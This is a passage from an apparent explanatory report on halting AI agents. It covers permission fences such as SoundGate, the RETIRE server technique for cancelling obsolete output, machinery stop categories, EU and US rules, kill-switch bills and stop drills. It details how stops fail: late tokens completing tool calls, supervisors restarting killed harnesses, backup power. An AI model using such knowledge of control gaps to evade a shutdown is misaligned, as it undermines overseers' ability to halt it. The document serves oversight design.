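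SoundGate cannot recall a refund it has already released, so a request sent just before the stop still needs checking. Once a run is cancelled, SoundGate blocks every change the run attempts, including cleanup, so an operator using it as designed can expect little cleanup from the harness beyond saving its records. The harness can still look up refunds, since reading does not require permission, but it cannot reverse one or cancel the export. A recovery process with a separate run identifier could make those changes, because SoundGate tracks cancellations by run.

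### RETIRE

Blocking an agent's tool calls does not stop the model from generating text. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aborted 18 requests in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and afterwards still received 170 tokens (pieces of text) that were already queued. If the late text completes a tool call, a harness that has not registered the stop could carry it out.

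The RETIRE system withdraws an old execution's authority before ending its work. It labels all work on a plan with a version number. When the agent's plan changes, the server raises the current number and rejects any output with an older one, checking a last time at the moment of delivery. It then stops the old computation at the next safe boundary, identifies the cached text that the old and new plans share, and starts the new plan from there. It frees the old plan's memory later so that the new plan does not have to wait.

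RETIRE also addresses the problem of deleted text remaining in a model's cache, because the new plan inherits only the text that both plans share. The server checks that no old computation can still write to the shared part before letting the new plan use it.

For a long prompt, RETIRE cut the time to shut down the old work from 3,213 to 129 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues also replayed the timing of 24 interruptions from the busiest two minutes in a month of recorded coding-agent use. With ordinary aborts, the server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final plans produced any output. With RETIRE, it delivered no obsolete tokens, and all nine final plans produced output. The added checks slowed normal text generation by about 1 percent.

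RETIRE covers only the model's output and cached text. It relies on the harness to decide which work to replace and to handle outside actions, so it cannot stop a refund call that the harness has already received. It also requires changes to the model server, which a company that rents a model from a provider cannot make. Zhang and colleagues designed it mainly for replacing one plan with another, and treat a final stop as a cancellation with no replacement plan.

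RETIRE can stop an obsolete tool call before it reaches the harness, and SoundGate can refuse the side effect if the call has already got through. Both remove permission first, so the slower work of ending processes and freeing memory can follow with little risk.

### Stop categories for machinery

The standard IEC 60204-1, known in Europe as EN 60204-1, makes a similar distinction for industrial machines. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* distinguishes three kinds of stop by what happens to the power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. *Stop Category*, from the control company wenglor, states which of them are allowed in an emergency.

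| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Permissible in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power to its actuators immediately | Immediate kill | Yes |
| 1 | It makes a controlled stop under power, then loses power | Stop request followed by a kill | Yes |
| 2 | It makes a controlled stop and keeps power | Stop request that leaves the harness running | No |

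A controlled stop can be the safer choice for a machine, for example when a powered brake halts a heavy blade sooner than friction would. According to a manual from JVL, a motor manufacturer, the choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine. The emergency stop must override all other functions in every mode.

By this standard, a request alone would not count as an emergency stop for an agent, even if the harness usually responds reliably. A framework's cancel function also falls short, because it leaves the process running, possibly with a thread that can still send a refund.

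A category 0 stop removes power from a machine's actuators but may leave its controller on. An agent's tools are its nearest equivalent to actuators, so a fence resembles a category 0 stop more closely than a kill does, since a kill switches off the controller. The fence takes away the agent's ability to act and leaves the harness running to record what happened.

Emergency stops are also a backup, not the main way to reduce a machine's risk, according to Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*. For the account-closing agent, a limit on the size and number of refunds would reduce the damage done before anybody noticed a fault.

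### Legal and official requirements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to ensure that the systems can be halted in a safe state, but only where this is appropriate and proportionate. A category 1 stop fits this wording best because it includes both a controlled halt and a guaranteed end. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so an agent's maker would have to define it in advance, for example as no open tool calls, no running jobs and a record of every refund.

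The requirement does not apply yet because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that only closes customers' accounts would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator may never have this duty.

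In the United States, the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies note that it may also suit companies that deploy them. It recommends building ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", which could include a fence to block activity and a kill to terminate it. It also recommends deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and using software to enforce those responses automatically.

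The guidance also lists collecting evidence and shutting activity down as separate practices. The two can conflict, because killing the harness erases whatever it holds only in memory. An operator can reduce the conflict by having the harness write its log as it works, or by freezing its processes for inspection before killing them. After a shutdown, the agencies recommend verifying and strengthening containment before any agent resumes work.

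Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

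### Disruption and drills

Stopping an agent can also disrupt the people and services that depend on it. McEachran warns that a kill switch could interrupt daily operations around the world. The danger grows the more a stop shuts down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) illustrates this by comparing a power cut to one chip with a power cut to a whole data center. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation may suspend far more than it needs to if it cannot tell how far an incident extends.

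This is a good argument against broad stops but a weak one against kills. Customers who cannot close their accounts while the agent is down are in the same position whether it exited gracefully or was killed. That harm therefore cancels out of the decision rule unless one method allows a faster restart. It matters more when the operator decides how much to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, finding out who controls it, and planning how to verify that it worked. In the refund case, this could mean blocking refunds while the agent keeps answering questions about accounts. A wider stop makes sense if the operator cannot tell which parts the fault has reached.

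A stop that nobody has tested may also fail. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The same backup would have defeated an attempt to stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity. On a smaller scale, a supervisor that restarts a killed harness also defeats the stop. The claim that companies rarely test their stops is plausible but lacks figures to support it.

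NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls before use and holding regular drills. One type of drill is a discussion exercise. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows who may order a stop, but not technical faults such as a refund tool whose thread keeps running after cancellation.

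Finding that out requires a technical drill. The operator can run a copy of the agent with a stand-in for the payment service, stop it at random moments, and compare the harness's log with the payments the stand-in received. Some drills should use a request and others a kill, and some should start with the fence switched off, because it could fail in a real emergency. The operator should repeat the drills after every framework upgrade, since an upgrade can change what a cancellation does.

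Drills also let the operator replace the invented figures in the decision rule with measured ones. The time each stop takes gives *t*, the share of clean stops gives *q*, and the work of sorting out the killed runs gives an estimate of *C*. However, a small number of drills leaves a lot of doubt. If all 20 of an operator's drills end cleanly, the true chance of a clean stop could still be as low as 86 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Using 86 percent in the main example lowers the threshold from 76 to about 51 dollars per second. The operator would need 59 clean stops in a row to support the 95 percent chance the example assumed, and even that result would apply only to the kinds of fault the drills included.
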